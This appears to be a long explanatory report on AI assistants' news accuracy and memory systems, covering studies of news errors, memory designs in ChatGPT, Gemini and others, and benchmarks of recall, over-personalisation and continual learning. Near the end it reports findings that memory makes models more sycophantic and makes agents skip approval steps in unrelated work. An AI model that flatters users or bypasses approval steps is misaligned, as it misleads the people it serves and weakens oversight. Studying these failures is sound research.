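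The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome. They compete with assistants for readers, and the EBU (2025) has pressed regulators to act on the findings. The broadcasters also asked for answers based on their own reporting where possible, which gave the assistants another way to make sourcing errors. But the raters knew the stories well, and some of the mistakes they describe are beyond dispute.

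Assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, which used answers from December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%. The real improvement may be larger, because the first study used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones.

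The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o and the Gemini answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now several generations old. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. A Polish readership research organisation presented its own replication in January 2026. The results were close to those from other countries, according to *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026).

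A later American study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, found even worse results. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and was published in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, with Grok the worst at nearly 52%. But Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, and Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data. Elections are also a hard subject, so the 36% shouldn't be generalized to all news.

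Assistants also often give links that don't lead to an article. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec and a link to an article about each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, 311 of the 839 links he received led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary. The task was unusually demanding because the chatbots had to choose the stories as well as report them, but it is close to what a morning briefing requires.

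### Newer models and human readers

The newest models in the tests with answer keys are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These tests do not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may well do better. On the 49 FreshQA questions that Hu and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 scored 85.7% with search and 69.4% without it. The score with search is about ten points higher than that of the best model in the DoorDash comparison, which used a larger and probably easier sample. But search added 16 points, about as much as it had added for the older models on average, so most of the improvement seems to lie in what the model already knew or could work out, which will not help with questions about yesterday's events.

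To pass the first level, looking up current public facts, an assistant has to be right as often as a careful person with a search engine. These studies don't measure how often such a person is right. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan compare AI systems only with one another. The people who checked their questions had the source articles in front of them, so their work doesn't show how often a person would have found the answer. The journalists in the EBU study rated assistants' answers but no human answers to the same questions, though even a good reporter working quickly would have made some errors under their criteria.

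The controlled test provides the closest thing to a human comparison. Two people reviewed 30 of its questions, chosen at random, and the distractors never kept them from identifying the correct answer. If they did this without seeing the answer key, the result would put the human success rate above about 90%, compared with 29% to 65% for the three models when distractors were present. But the review was a check on the quality of the questions, and the two people may have taken far longer than anyone would spend looking up news of a train strike.

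People who use a search engine don't always read carefully, and the search engine itself can mislead them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news claims. They asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

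## How does an assistant come to know its user?

An assistant can look up news on the public web, but facts about the user have to come from the user, who mentions them in chats or lets the assistant read their mail, calendar and photos. Like the news, these facts reach the model through the context window, so a program has to record them, or find them where they are already stored, and choose which ones the model will read. Assistants do this in five main ways.

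| Design | What the software writes | When it writes | How the model gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | Short statements, such as "is vegetarian" | During a chat, usually on request | The notes go into the context window of later chats |
| Search over past chats | Nothing beyond the chats themselves | As the user chats | A search finds passages that bear on the new request |
| Background profile | A summary drawn from many chats | Between chats, repeatedly | Relevant parts of the summary go into the window |
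| Connected apps | Nothing, since the mail and photos already exist | Does not apply | Searches run when the user asks something |
| Agents' files | Notes on the work so far | While the agent works | The agent opens the files when it resumes |

Most products now combine several of these.

### From notes to a profile

OpenAI started with saved notes in April 2024. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's post introducing the current system, explains that ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as a user telling it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. If the user mentioned the trip only while asking about luggage, ChatGPT might not save a note. OpenAI compares the result to talking to a person who jots down a few things and forgets the rest. The notes also went stale; in August, the list would still show the July trip as a plan.

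An assistant that can search past chats doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter. Google added this ability to Gemini for paying users in February 2025. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) describes it as using information from relevant chats, whether the user returns to an old topic or asks for a summary of an earlier conversation. Free users around the world got it a year later. According to *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (9to5Google, 2026), they don't have to mention the earlier chat and can ask afterwards whether Gemini used any. But a search can return an outdated fact along with its replacement, as with the guest list on which Ben replaced Anna.

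In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that reads across many conversations and writes a combined record of what they reveal about the user. It can pick up facts that the user mentions without asking the assistant to remember them. New chats then built on earlier ones automatically, much as Gemini's already did (The Decoder, *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users*). For the next year, dreaming ran alongside the saved notes, because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to replace them.

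ChatGPT's current memory system dates from 4 June 2026 and relies on a much-improved version of dreaming, according to KOSMO's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users now see a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. Scores on OpenAI's own tests rose with each of the three versions.

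The profile covers preferences the user has stated, such as an instruction ("don't bring up Stan again") or a constraint like being vegetarian. It also covers implied preferences. For example, someone who lives near San Francisco presumably wants restaurant recommendations there.

The main advantage over saved notes is that the background process can revise what it wrote earlier. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI gives the example of a user who is back home and asks for takeaway food that is still open. With the old entry, ChatGPT responds as if the user were in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and suggests McDonald's delivery and a 24-hour prata restaurant. With the new one, it lists places near the user's home in Portola Valley, California, where it is Saturday evening. The trip stays in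 the profile, so ChatGPT can still use it to help with the next holiday.

To make this change, a program needs the date of the original remark, to determine which July the user meant, and a rough end date for the trip. It also has to assume that the trip took place. If the user cancelled it and never told ChatGPT, the profile will contain a trip that never happened. "Planned to be in Singapore in July 2026" would be safer, and would work just as well to stop the assistant from recommending a prata restaurant.

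### Restaurants near the hotel

Google's Personal Intelligence, a feature of Gemini that launched on 14 January 2026, starts from records that people already have. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes using it in the queue at a tyre shop. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres because Google Photos showed family road trips to Oklahoma. It also read the van's number plate from another photo and identified the exact version of the van from Gmail. Woodward runs the Gemini app, so his account is not independent, but it shows that the assistant can use facts its user has presumably never told it, such as a number plate.

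*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives a longer example, the request "Plan a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel", which names neither the city nor the hotel. In outline, the system handles it as follows.

1. The model works out which personal facts the task depends on. These are the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time, the restaurants the user has liked before and the places they have saved to try.
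2. It searches recent emails for the trip, which gives it the hotel and the dates.
3. It runs further searches for related information, such as past restaurant bookings. It can also draw on photos, earlier Gemini chats, Google searches and YouTube history.
4. Software selects and condenses what these searches found, so that the useful part fits in the context window. Google calls this context packing.
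5. The model combines these facts with information about restaurants in the area and writes the list.

The searches rely partly on dense retrieval, which compares meanings instead of words. A separate model turns each email into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software also turns the search request into a vector and looks for the emails with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A search for "hotel" can therefore find a message that says only "your stay from 12 to 15 May".

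Packing is necessary because the records are far too long to fit in the model's context window. Suppose someone has 100,000 emails averaging 300 tokens each. That is 30 million tokens, and Gemini 3's window holds one million, so 29 out of every 30 emails would have to be left out. If the person also has 20,000 photos at 1,000 tokens each, that adds another 20 million. Venkatachary says that a user's emails and photos often exceed the window by "orders of magnitude", which would mean 100 million tokens or more.

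Filling the window for every question about restaurants would also be slow and expensive, so the practical limit is lower. If the software allows 20,000 tokens for personal facts, it has room for 67 complete emails, or one in 1,500. Condensing a hotel confirmation to the name, address and dates might shrink it from 300 tokens to 20, and at that size the same space holds facts from 1,000 emails. But the condensed version leaves out the cancellation terms, so if the user asks whether they can still cancel, the assistant has to go back to the email.

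Google has since extended the feature to Android Auto, its software for using a phone on a car's screen. A driver can say "take me to my doctor's appointment" without giving an address, as Engadget's *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* reports. Business Today's *Google Gemini in Android Auto can now use your Gmail and Photos* describes a driver asking for directions to a car wash that appears in last week's photos.

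ChatGPT can read connected apps too, including Gmail. Since late October 2026 it has also been able to search a user's iCloud mail and read and change their iCloud calendar, which would cover much of the work of moving a dinner. Remembered facts can also improve a web search. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may add details such as the user's location or diet to a query. For the train strike, that could supply the region the user left out.

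### Notes that agents keep for themselves

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, often for hours, and may fill its context window several times before it finishes. A simple remedy is to give it a folder where it records what it has done, what it has learned and what remains, and to have it read those files when it starts again. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. In September 2025, Anthropic also released a tool that lets developers give Claude a memory folder where it can create, change and delete files.

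These notes can hold details that a profile of the user would probably leave out. After rescheduling a dinner, an agent might write that the restaurant accepts changes only by phone and before noon. Next time, it can start with the phone number. The notes are also easy to inspect because they are ordinary text. But their quality depends on how well the agent judges what will be useful later, and if it writes down a mistaken conclusion, it will read it again at the start of every session.

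OpenAI now sells consumers agents that can keep working on a task between conversations. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe these agents, called "dots", each of which has a cloud computer. Since 28 October, some American subscribers have been able to text with their dot, which has the same memory there as in the app and can text first when it has an update. ChatGPT can also start an automation when something changes in a connected app. This avoids some of the repeated checking described earlier, but only for events that reach the user's own apps.

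### What has shipped, and to whom

Companies often announce these features for everyone but release them first to a small group. The table shows who could use some of them and when.

| Feature | From | Available to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, past chats | February 2025 | Paying users, then free users worldwide from February 2026 | Citron; 9to5Google |
| ChatGPT, first version of dreaming | April 2025 | Plus and Pro subscribers at first, but not in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK or Switzerland | The Decoder |
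| Gemini, Personal Intelligence | January 2026 | US subscribers, then free accounts from March 2026 | Woodward; Engadget |
| ChatGPT, current memory | June 2026 | Plus and Pro subscribers in the US, then more countries and plans | KOSMO |
| ChatGPT, dots | September 2026 | Adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans; Pro users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland excluded at launch | OpenAI |
| Android Auto, Personal Intelligence | October 2026 | Adults with personal accounts, but not in the EEA, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria | Business Today |
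| ChatGPT, iCloud mail and calendar | October 2026 | All plans | OpenAI |

Memory of past chats has reached free users, but the agents that do the most with personal data are still limited to expensive plans. Three of the seven offerings in the table are unavailable in much of Europe. Personal Intelligence also excludes business and school accounts, so people can't use it with their company email.

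Google is bringing personal data into more of its products. Gemini Live, the spoken version of Gemini, can draw on past chats and some connected apps, as 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported in June. In November, Google began letting users connect Google Wallet to AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, so that answers can take their spending into account. AI Mode can read Wallet information but can't move money. Google promised to add access to Drive documents and Gemini chats in the following weeks.

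Other large companies have built on the same ideas. Anthropic's Claude became able to search past chats in August 2025 and gained a profile of the user that autumn, with a separate memory for each project. In January 2025 Meta began to let its assistant in the US and Canada use details from people's Facebook and Instagram accounts, such as where they live, so Meta knew something about many users before their first chat. Apple announced a version of Siri in June 2024 that would draw on the user's messages and mail, but postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini.

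Microsoft's Copilot has kept facts about its users since April 2025. That month Microsoft also released Recall, which regularly saves screenshots on some Windows computers so that people can search for things they have seen. OpenAI's Computer History, from August 2026, has a similar purpose but records less. It keeps a log of what the user does in chosen apps and websites on a Mac, without screenshots or sound. In business accounts, an administrator has to allow it and then each member has to opt in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026).

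### What users can see and change

Saved notes were easy to check because the user could read the full list of what the assistant remembered. A profile that software keeps rewriting needs a separate page to show the user what it contains. ChatGPT has had such a page, the memory summary, since June 2026. Users can type a correction, highlight a passage that is wrong or give instructions about which topics ChatGPT should bring up. Some answers also have a "Sources" button that leads to the chats, files or emails that influenced them.

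OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out details that ChatGPT may still use, and that the sources may not include everything that shaped an answer. So even if the summary doesn't mention a user's illness, ChatGPT may still have a record of it.

Deleting a fact is harder than correcting one. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up but doesn't delete it. To remove the fact, the user has to delete it from the summary and any saved notes, along with every chat and file that contains it, including archived chats. If it is also in a connected mailbox, they have to remove it there or disconnect the app. Deleting only the chat may not be enough, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that this was already true of the first version of memory. Switching memory off doesn't delete the chats, so ChatGPT can learn the same facts from them again if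 the user switches it back on.

Gemini got its own Memory summary in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it in the Personal Intelligence menu under Settings. It sorts what Gemini has gathered about the user into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can rewrite or delete any line, or describe a change and let Gemini make it. A history shows what changed and when. Officially, the summary is for adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan and use Gemini in English. Keverenge could also use it with a free account outside the US, which Google may not have intended. It worked there in desktop and phone browsers but not in the Gemini phone app.

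In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reporter thought his profile was remarkably accurate overall, but it had confused some of his real interests with subjects he had raised only to test Gemini. A profile built from chats is likely to contain such mistakes, because a question about a hobby looks much the same whether or not the user practises it.

In Gemini, the "Keep Activity" setting determines whether Google saves a user's chats, and "Memory" determines whether Gemini builds a profile from them, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Memory can't work without Keep Activity because it relies on the saved chats. Turning Memory off stops Gemini from learning new facts but keeps the old ones. By contrast, when a user turns off "Reference chat history" on a ChatGPT account that has this setting, OpenAI schedules what it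 has derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

Both assistants offer temporary chats for conversations that should leave nothing in memory. ChatGPT lets the user choose at the start whether such a chat may use existing memories. It can also restrict memory to one project, so that chats about a client don't influence chats about a holiday.

Not everyone wants an assistant to keep rewriting its profile of them. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objects to the change because saved notes had served as a "lightweight configuration layer", a set of exact standing instructions. A summary may paraphrase or drop an instruction such as "always give prices without tax". Custom instructions are a better place for such a rule, because the user writes them and ChatGPT doesn't revise them. Users can also return to the old list of saved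 notes where that option is available.

Users can also take their profile to another assistant. According to Google's *Make the switch*, Gemini provides a prompt that users paste into their old assistant, which then writes a summary of their preferences that they can paste into Gemini. This is quick, but the old assistant may be summarizing what was already a summary. Google also lets users import their full chat history, which preserves more.

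### How each design can miss the shellfish

Suppose one of the dinner guests is allergic to shellfish, and the user mentioned this in March while complaining about a bad evening out. In October, the user asks the assistant to find a restaurant for Thursday. Each design can miss the allergy for a different reason.

Saved notes won't include something the user mentioned in March if nothing prompted the assistant to write it down then. The user was complaining about a restaurant and had no reason to add "remember this".

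A background profile has a better chance, since the process that writes it reads the whole chat. But that process has to select what to keep without any information about the dinner in October. "Often eats out with friends" is a fair summary of several such chats but useless for this booking. Technical details can be lost in the same way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks which flash trigger to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT can answer only because it has the exact camera, housing and lights. A profile that said "enjoys underwater photography" would have led to a general shopping list. The software can look up such details later only if it keeps the original chats. ChatGPT's Meetings feature, for example, deletes the audio once it has written its notes, so nobody can check the recording for a figure that the notes left out.

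Search over past chats can still find the exact words from March, but only if the model runs the right search. "Find a restaurant for Thursday" is not close in meaning to a complaint about a prawn curry, so the model has to search for the guests' names or for allergies. The same applies to connected apps, and retrieval gets harder as a request depends on more facts. If four facts are in four different places and each search has an independent 90% chance of finding the right one, the assistant will find all four only 66% of the time. Venkatachary lists incomplete retrieval among the known problems of Personal Intelligence, and warns that a summary of last month's activities may cover only a fraction of them.

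An agent's files would include the guest's allergy if someone had mentioned it when the agent booked an earlier dinner for that guest. If someone had mentioned the allergy to the ordinary chatbot in March, the agent would have that information only if the two systems share a memory.

Combining designs closes some of these gaps. A profile could briefly note that this guest has a food allergy, which would prompt the model to search the old chats for details. That still depends on the background process having recorded the remark in March. And if the guest told the user about the allergy over the phone, it won't be in the chats, the mailbox or the agent's files until someone writes it down.

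## How well do assistants remember and use what they know about a person?

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's newest memory system still gets about one fact in six wrong. OpenAI tests three abilities. It tests factual recall with questions like the one about underwater camera equipment. To test whether the system applies preferences, it might have a vegetarian ask for meal ideas without mentioning their diet. To test whether the system keeps up with changes over time, it asks questions whose answers depend on what has happened since the user last spoke, such as the end of a trip.

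Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores. The 2025 system combined saved notes with the first version of dreaming, and the 2026 system is the one OpenAI released in June.

| Ability | 2025 | 2026 | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% | 46% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | 36% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% | 48% |

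OpenAI also tested the saved notes of 2024, but Neowin gives no scores for them. All three measures improved a lot in one year. But OpenAI evaluated its own product internally, so outsiders can't check how hard the questions were or how strictly it marked the answers. The scores are also for the version of memory that paying users get, and free users may get worse results.

### When a task needs several facts

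Moving a dinner could easily depend on five personal facts: the date of the booking, the current guest list, a shellfish allergy, one guest's Friday flight and how far another is willing to walk. If the assistant gets each fact right 82.8% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right with probability 0.828⁵, or about 39%. At the 2025 rate of 67.9%, the probability would have been 14%. To get all five right nine times out of ten, it would need to get each one right about 98% of the time.

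Independence means that missing one fact makes the assistant no more likely to miss another. In practice, misses probably cluster, for example when the user mentioned several of the facts in one old chat that the search didn't find. If the assistant always got all five facts right or all five wrong, it would succeed 82.8% of the time, so the true figure is probably between 39% and 83%. The calculation also treats OpenAI's score as the success rate for a single fact, although some of OpenAI's questions may require more than one.

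### The older tests

Two tests from 2024, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, are still common in memory research. Both use questions about earlier conversations. LoCoMo's conversations run to about 10,000 tokens, which a current model can read all at once, so the test hardly requires a memory system. LongMemEval is harder, with 500 questions, up to 1.5 million tokens of chats, and some facts that the user later changes. But Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need information from at most two earlier conversations.

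It is unclear how close the best systems are to a perfect score. *Memory Type Varies* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses both tests to compare search methods, and reports that its own method improves the accuracy of the top search result by up to 16%. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a LoCoMo score of 38.9 out of 100 for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw was using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so leading products may do far better. Even a perfect score would mostly mean that a system can find one or two old remarks.

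### Four years of mail and photos

ATM-Bench, which Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *According to Me*, is closer to what a personal assistant must handle. It contains 6,741 emails, 3,759 photos and 533 short videos from about four years of real life. To protect the people involved, the researchers had software rewrite the emails and replaced private details with invented ones. Five people then spent about 200 hours writing questions and noting which records contain the answers. A typical question asks for the name of a restaurant in Sligo where the user had a good meal of beef and fish.

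The ordinary questions require 1.6 records on average to answer, and the hard ones require 6.3. The earliest and latest records needed for a hard question are 226 days apart on average.

| System | Ordinary questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best memory system, with a small model | 51.0% | 17.6% |
| The same small model, with the right records supplied | 77.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5, with the right records supplied | 85.3% | 74.7% |

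The small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did much better when it was given the records than when it had to find them. On the hard questions, the memory systems' searches returned fewer than 40% of the necessary records in their first ten results. GPT-5 did even better with the same records, so much of the remaining gap is due to the small model.

The 17.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how ChatGPT or Gemini would do. The study didn't test a leading model combined with a memory search, and the hard set has only 25 questions, so each one is worth four percentage points. GPT-5's score is more worrying, because it got about a quarter of the hard questions wrong even when it was given all the evidence.

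GPT-5 miscalculated the cost of hotels on a trip to Portugal. It answered €853.26 instead of €842.97 because one of the two prices it added came from a booking confirmation that a later invoice had corrected. It also misidentified the restaurant in Sligo, naming a kebab shop because one photo of the meal had the wrong location attached, although another photo from the same few minutes had the right one.

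How the software records a memory also matters. Mei and colleagues compared ordinary descriptions with entries that had separate fields for the time, the place and the people or things involved. Both contained the same information, but with separate fields, the small model's score on the hard questions rose from 25.6% to 47.3% when it had the right records. For a dinner, "Thursday" is presumably easier to use in a date field than somewhere in a paragraph.

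### Facts that stop being true

A friend who moves house leaves two addresses in the user's chats. If an assistant answers with both, a test that only looks for the new address will give it full marks. Memora, the test that Uddin and colleagues designed, takes marks off for the old one. Its score for each question is

max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer contains, and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of current and outdated facts. With one of each, λ is ½, and an answer that gives both addresses has P = 1 and F = 0, so it scores 0.5. An answer that gives only the old address scores zero.

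The researchers simulated the chats of ten invented professionals over a week, a month and three months. Some questions require the system to remember details, such as the contents of a project plan. Others require it to reason, for example about how much of a budget is left, or to recommend something that fits the user's current taste. The table shows the best score any system achieved, out of 100. In most rows, the best scores came from different systems.

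| Task | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 71.8 | 44.1 | 40.8 |
| Recommending | 68.9 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Reasoning | 30.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The three-month histories contain nearly 2,000 chats per person, or about 22 a day. Someone who has three chats a day would take almost two years to reach that number, so the decline would be slower for most users. The test also never paired a strong model with a memory system. All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, while newer models such as GPT-5.2 were given only as much of the raw history as fit in their context windows. A current product could score well above these figures. The difference between tasks is probably more reliable, and almost every system scored lowest on reasoning.

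Uddin and colleagues also examined 75 wrong answers from the best memory systems, 25 for each task. All the reasoning errors and 72% of the remembering errors involved incomplete retrieval. With recommendations, the main problem was outdated information, which caused 64% of the errors. For example, a system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. As the histories grew from a week to three months, the memory systems lost more marks for using outdated facts.

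### Knowing the person and knowing the procedure

A good human assistant knows that their employer likes a quiet table and that the restaurant takes changes only by phone. Researchers call the second kind of knowledge, how to do things, procedural memory. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it together with memory of the user in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*. Their test, PraxisMemBench, follows 20 invented people through 25 sessions each, with tasks in apps for purposes such as travel, shopping and food. Of the 360 tasks that involve using an app or producing a document, 303 need both kinds of memory. Later requests leave out what the user has already explained, and mistakes in the assistant's notes carry over from one session to the next.

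The assistant, which ran on Qwen3.7-Plus rather than Claude, completed 20.6% of sessions with Claude Code's memory system. It completed 40.8% with the researchers' own system, which they trained to keep its notes correct and well organised. When they supplied perfect memory instead, success rose to between 77% and 99%, depending on the type of task, so most of the failures came from memory.

The app tasks also show errors compounding in practice. The assistant with Claude Code's memory got 71.9% of individual steps right but completed only 22.4% of sessions.

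As three memory systems accumulated notes, the share of their failures caused by not finding a necessary fact fell from 40% in early sessions to 27% in late ones. In the other failures, the system had found something relevant but didn't connect the facts properly, or used an entry that didn't apply. For example, an assistant might have both the rule about phoning the restaurant and the employer's new choice of restaurant, but phone the old one. Keeping personal and procedural notes in separate stores did not solve this. An assistant with two stores completed about 85% of the work on tasks that needed only one kind of memory, but 78% when the user's circumstances determined which procedure was right.

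### The errors Google expects

When Google launched Personal Intelligence, Venkatachary published a list of its known errors, which have different causes. In a storage failure, the fact is missing or wrong in the material the assistant can read. In a retrieval failure, the fact is on record but doesn't reach the context window. In a judgement failure, the necessary text is in the context window, but the model misreads it or uses it where it isn't relevant. Google doesn't sort its list this way, so the last column is an inference from its examples.

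| Error | Google's example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Over-personalisation | A coffee lover asks for a trip to Australia and gets a tour of coffee shops | Judgement |
| Confusing the user with a relative | Gemini suggests heavy metal concerts because the user once bought tickets for a brother | Judgement, or storage if no record says they were a gift |
| Misreading relationships | Gemini takes the user's mother for a grandmother | Judgement |
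| Mixed-up timelines | Gemini treats an application deadline as past when it is still to come | Judgement |
| Missed life changes | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Storage |
| Taking a receipt for a completed act | Gemini recommends the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day | Retrieval |
| Ignored corrections | Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | Storage or retrieval |

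Some of these errors can have more than one cause. A search for past purchases may find the receipt for a book but miss the refund. But GPT-5 had both the booking and the later invoice for the Portuguese hotels, so its similar mistake there was a failure of judgement. According to Venkatachary, Gemini often misses corrections when a request is ambiguous. This may be because a search for "dinner" doesn't find them, just as it could miss the shellfish allergy.

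The causes need different remedies. Better search would help with the returned book. It can't help with a separation the user has never written about, so the assistant has to ask, or at least avoid assuming that nothing has changed. For the trip to Australia, better search might do harm by finding more emails about coffee.

### Can memory make answers worse?

OpenAI's demonstration of how ChatGPT follows preferences shows how hard it is to judge how much personalisation is too much. A user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT remembers an interest in wildlife photography and suggests a bird park and a night safari, which seems useful. It also remembers that the user dislikes cramped seating, so it puts the city's hawker centres, its well-known food halls, last of five recommendations. Some users would be grateful, but others would feel they had missed the city's best food.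 OpenAI presents the answer as a success. None of OpenAI's three scores specifically measures over-personalisation, so they may not show whether ChatGPT has started to overuse preferences.

PersistBench tests for this. *Memadapter* (2026) reproduces part of the benchmark's marking instructions, which let an assistant use a fact from another part of the user's life only if the fact is necessary, makes the answer materially better, or belongs to a subject the user has asked it to include. Any other use counts as leakage. The instructions also separate personalisation from sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The assistant may adapt an answer's style or format to the user, but not change facts or moral judgements to suit the user's views. For example, if someone has often said that rail unions always back down, an assistant shouldn't play down Thursday's strike to please them.

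Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran 200 PersistBench prompts for each problem on six models with four memory systems. For sycophancy, they also ran the models without memory. The ranges cover the four memory systems.

| Model | Sycophancy without memory | Sycophancy with memory | Leakage with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 30.5% | 76.5–90.0% | 71.0–81.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.0% | 47.5–53.5% | 12.0–17.0% |
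| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 32.5–34.5% | 24.5–27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | 35.5–43.5% | 29.5–38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5% | 37.0–42.0% | 19.0–26.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.5% | 7.5–8.5% | 1.5–2.0% |

Memory made every model more sycophantic, and the average rate roughly doubled, from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. But the rate differed more between models than between memory systems. Even with memory, GPT-5.1 was less sycophantic than any of the other models without it, so the problem seems to depend heavily on how developers train the model. The prompts are meant to provoke these failures, so ordinary users would see them less often. GPT-4o-mini graded all the answers, and a different judge might have counted more or fewer of them as sycophantic.

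Memory can also affect what an agent does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that remembering user traits such as impatience made agents more likely to change safety settings in unrelated work, for example by skipping an approval step. This could be harmful if an agent mistakes a preference for short answers for impatience.

Part of the problem is that memory systems select facts by similarity of meaning. *OP-Bench* (2026), another test of over-personalisation, found that they retrieve memories even when none is relevant, and that models then attend too much to them. A memory can also be close in meaning to a request but not belong in the answer. For example, a user's views on rail unions are close in meaning to a question about a rail strike, but they don't help predict whether the trains will run.

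Fairly simple changes can reduce these failures. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. The best version reduced leakage by 8.8% on average across seven models and kept the useful effects of memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small filter that compares each memory with the request before the model sees it. In OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, the filter cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. The LoCoMo score rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so at least in that test, the agent didn't have to give up useful memories to avoid irrelevant ones.

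There is much less evidence on whether memory makes answers better for users. In the comparison with and without memory, a language model graded the answers and the users were not real. People did judge the answers in the study by Zhang, Liu and August, but few of its requests were about personal matters. A company with millions of users could get a clearer result by answering some randomly chosen requests both with and without memory, then asking users to choose between the two answers without telling them which is which.

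## Must the model itself learn, or is looking things up enough?

All the memory systems described so far change what the model reads without changing its weights. Some critics think an assistant built this way can't become as useful as an experienced employee, however good its notes are. Others expect better notes, longer context windows and a new model every few months to do most of what learning in the weights would do.

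### What a worker learns in six months

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the critics' case in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his show. He rates them five out of ten at these tasks and still pays a person to do the transcripts. He argues that a person may start out no better than the model but improves with practice. His editors became very good by noticing small things, such as what the audience responds to, without anyone designing a training course for each part of the job.

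Patel compares this to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. No child would learn if the teacher sent each pupil away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next pupil, who had never held the instrument. Patel thinks users of language models are in that teacher's position, since all they can do is improve the instructions.

He accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites some paragraphs it starts to make good ones. The model loses that feel for his style when the session ends. Summaries of the session preserve only part of it. Claude Code has undone improvements that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for them.

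The saxophone example suits Patel's argument because playing depends on physical skill that nobody can put into words, whereas an instruction like "Phone the restaurant before noon" is easy to write down. Patel himself expects summaries to work better in software, where most of the work is text. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of an assistant's job takes skill that is hard to write down, as editing a video does.

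AI companies pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this would make little sense if a system that learns like a person were close. But a company that expected a better learner in two years might still pay for such training, because it has products to sell in the meantime.

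### Gwern's version

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen goes further and proposes models that train continually on one person's writing and decisions. He has founded a company to build them, so he has a stake in the argument. He makes three main claims about models with fixed weights.

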